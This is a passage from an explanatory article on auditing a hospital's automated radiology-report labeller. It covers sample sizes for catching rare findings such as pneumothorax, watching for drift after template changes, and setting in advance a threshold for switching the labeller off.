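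This audit is almost useless for rare findings. If 1% of reports describe a pneumothorax, a random sample of 300 would include about three of them. A labeller that always answered "absent" would be wrong about only 1% of reports, and would have about a 5% chance of passing the audit with no errors. A labeller that missed half of all cases would have a 22% chance.

The hospital therefore needs two extra samples for each rare but important finding, such as pneumothorax. To measure false alarms, people can check a random sample of the reports the labeller marked "present". To measure misses, they need reports that describe a pneumothorax and were found without using the labeller. If the labeller gets 100 out of 100 such reports right, its miss rate is probably below 3%. If it misses five of the 100, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

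Finding those 100 reports would mean reading about 10,000 chosen at random. Searching for the word "pneumothorax" would reduce this to about 3,600 if 36% of reports mention it, as in the Stanford data, and if every true case uses the word. Using the records of patients who received a chest drain would be quicker still. But those patients tend to have large, plainly described pneumothoraces, so the sample would include few of the small or doubtful ones that a labeller is most likely to miss.

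### Watching for drift

Labellers can get worse without any change to the software, for example when a hospital adopts a new report template or hires radiologists who write differently. The FDA asked for advice on this in September 2025. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical Devices* lists monitoring tools and triggers for reassessment among the topics the FDA asked about.

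A program can track some warning signs without expert labels. For each site, it can record the share of reports with each label, the average probability, the share deferred and the share with no valid output. These figures are easy to collect but can be slow to show a problem. The invented labeller marks about 100 of 1,000 reports "present" each week, and that number would usually vary between 72 and 128 by chance alone. Suppose a new template makes it miss half of the 32 true cases it used to find each week. The weekly count would fall to about 84, which looks normal. The total would take about four weeks to fall clearly outside the expected range, and by then the labeller would have missed 64 cases it would previously have found.

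For urgent findings, the hospital therefore shouldn't rely on these counts alone. Whenever it changes a template or adds a site, people should check a fresh sample straight away.

### Deciding when to stop

The hospital should write down in advance what would make it switch the labeller off, and name someone who can do so without waiting for a committee. If it tolerates an error rate of 1% and audits 300 accepted labels a month, it should expect about three errors a month at that rate. Eight or more would turn up in only about one month in 100, so eight is a reasonable number at which to stop. If the rate rose to 3%, the audit would find eight or more errors in the first month about two times out of three.

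Staff should investigate every missed urgent finding as it is discovered, rather than wait for eight of them, and look for other reports with the same wording. If the labeller classifies "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as ruling out pneumothorax, it has probably done so many times.

Switching the labeller off is also risky, because clinicians used to its alerts may take an unflagged report as reassuring. The hospital therefore has to tell them at once that the labeller is no longer checking reports.
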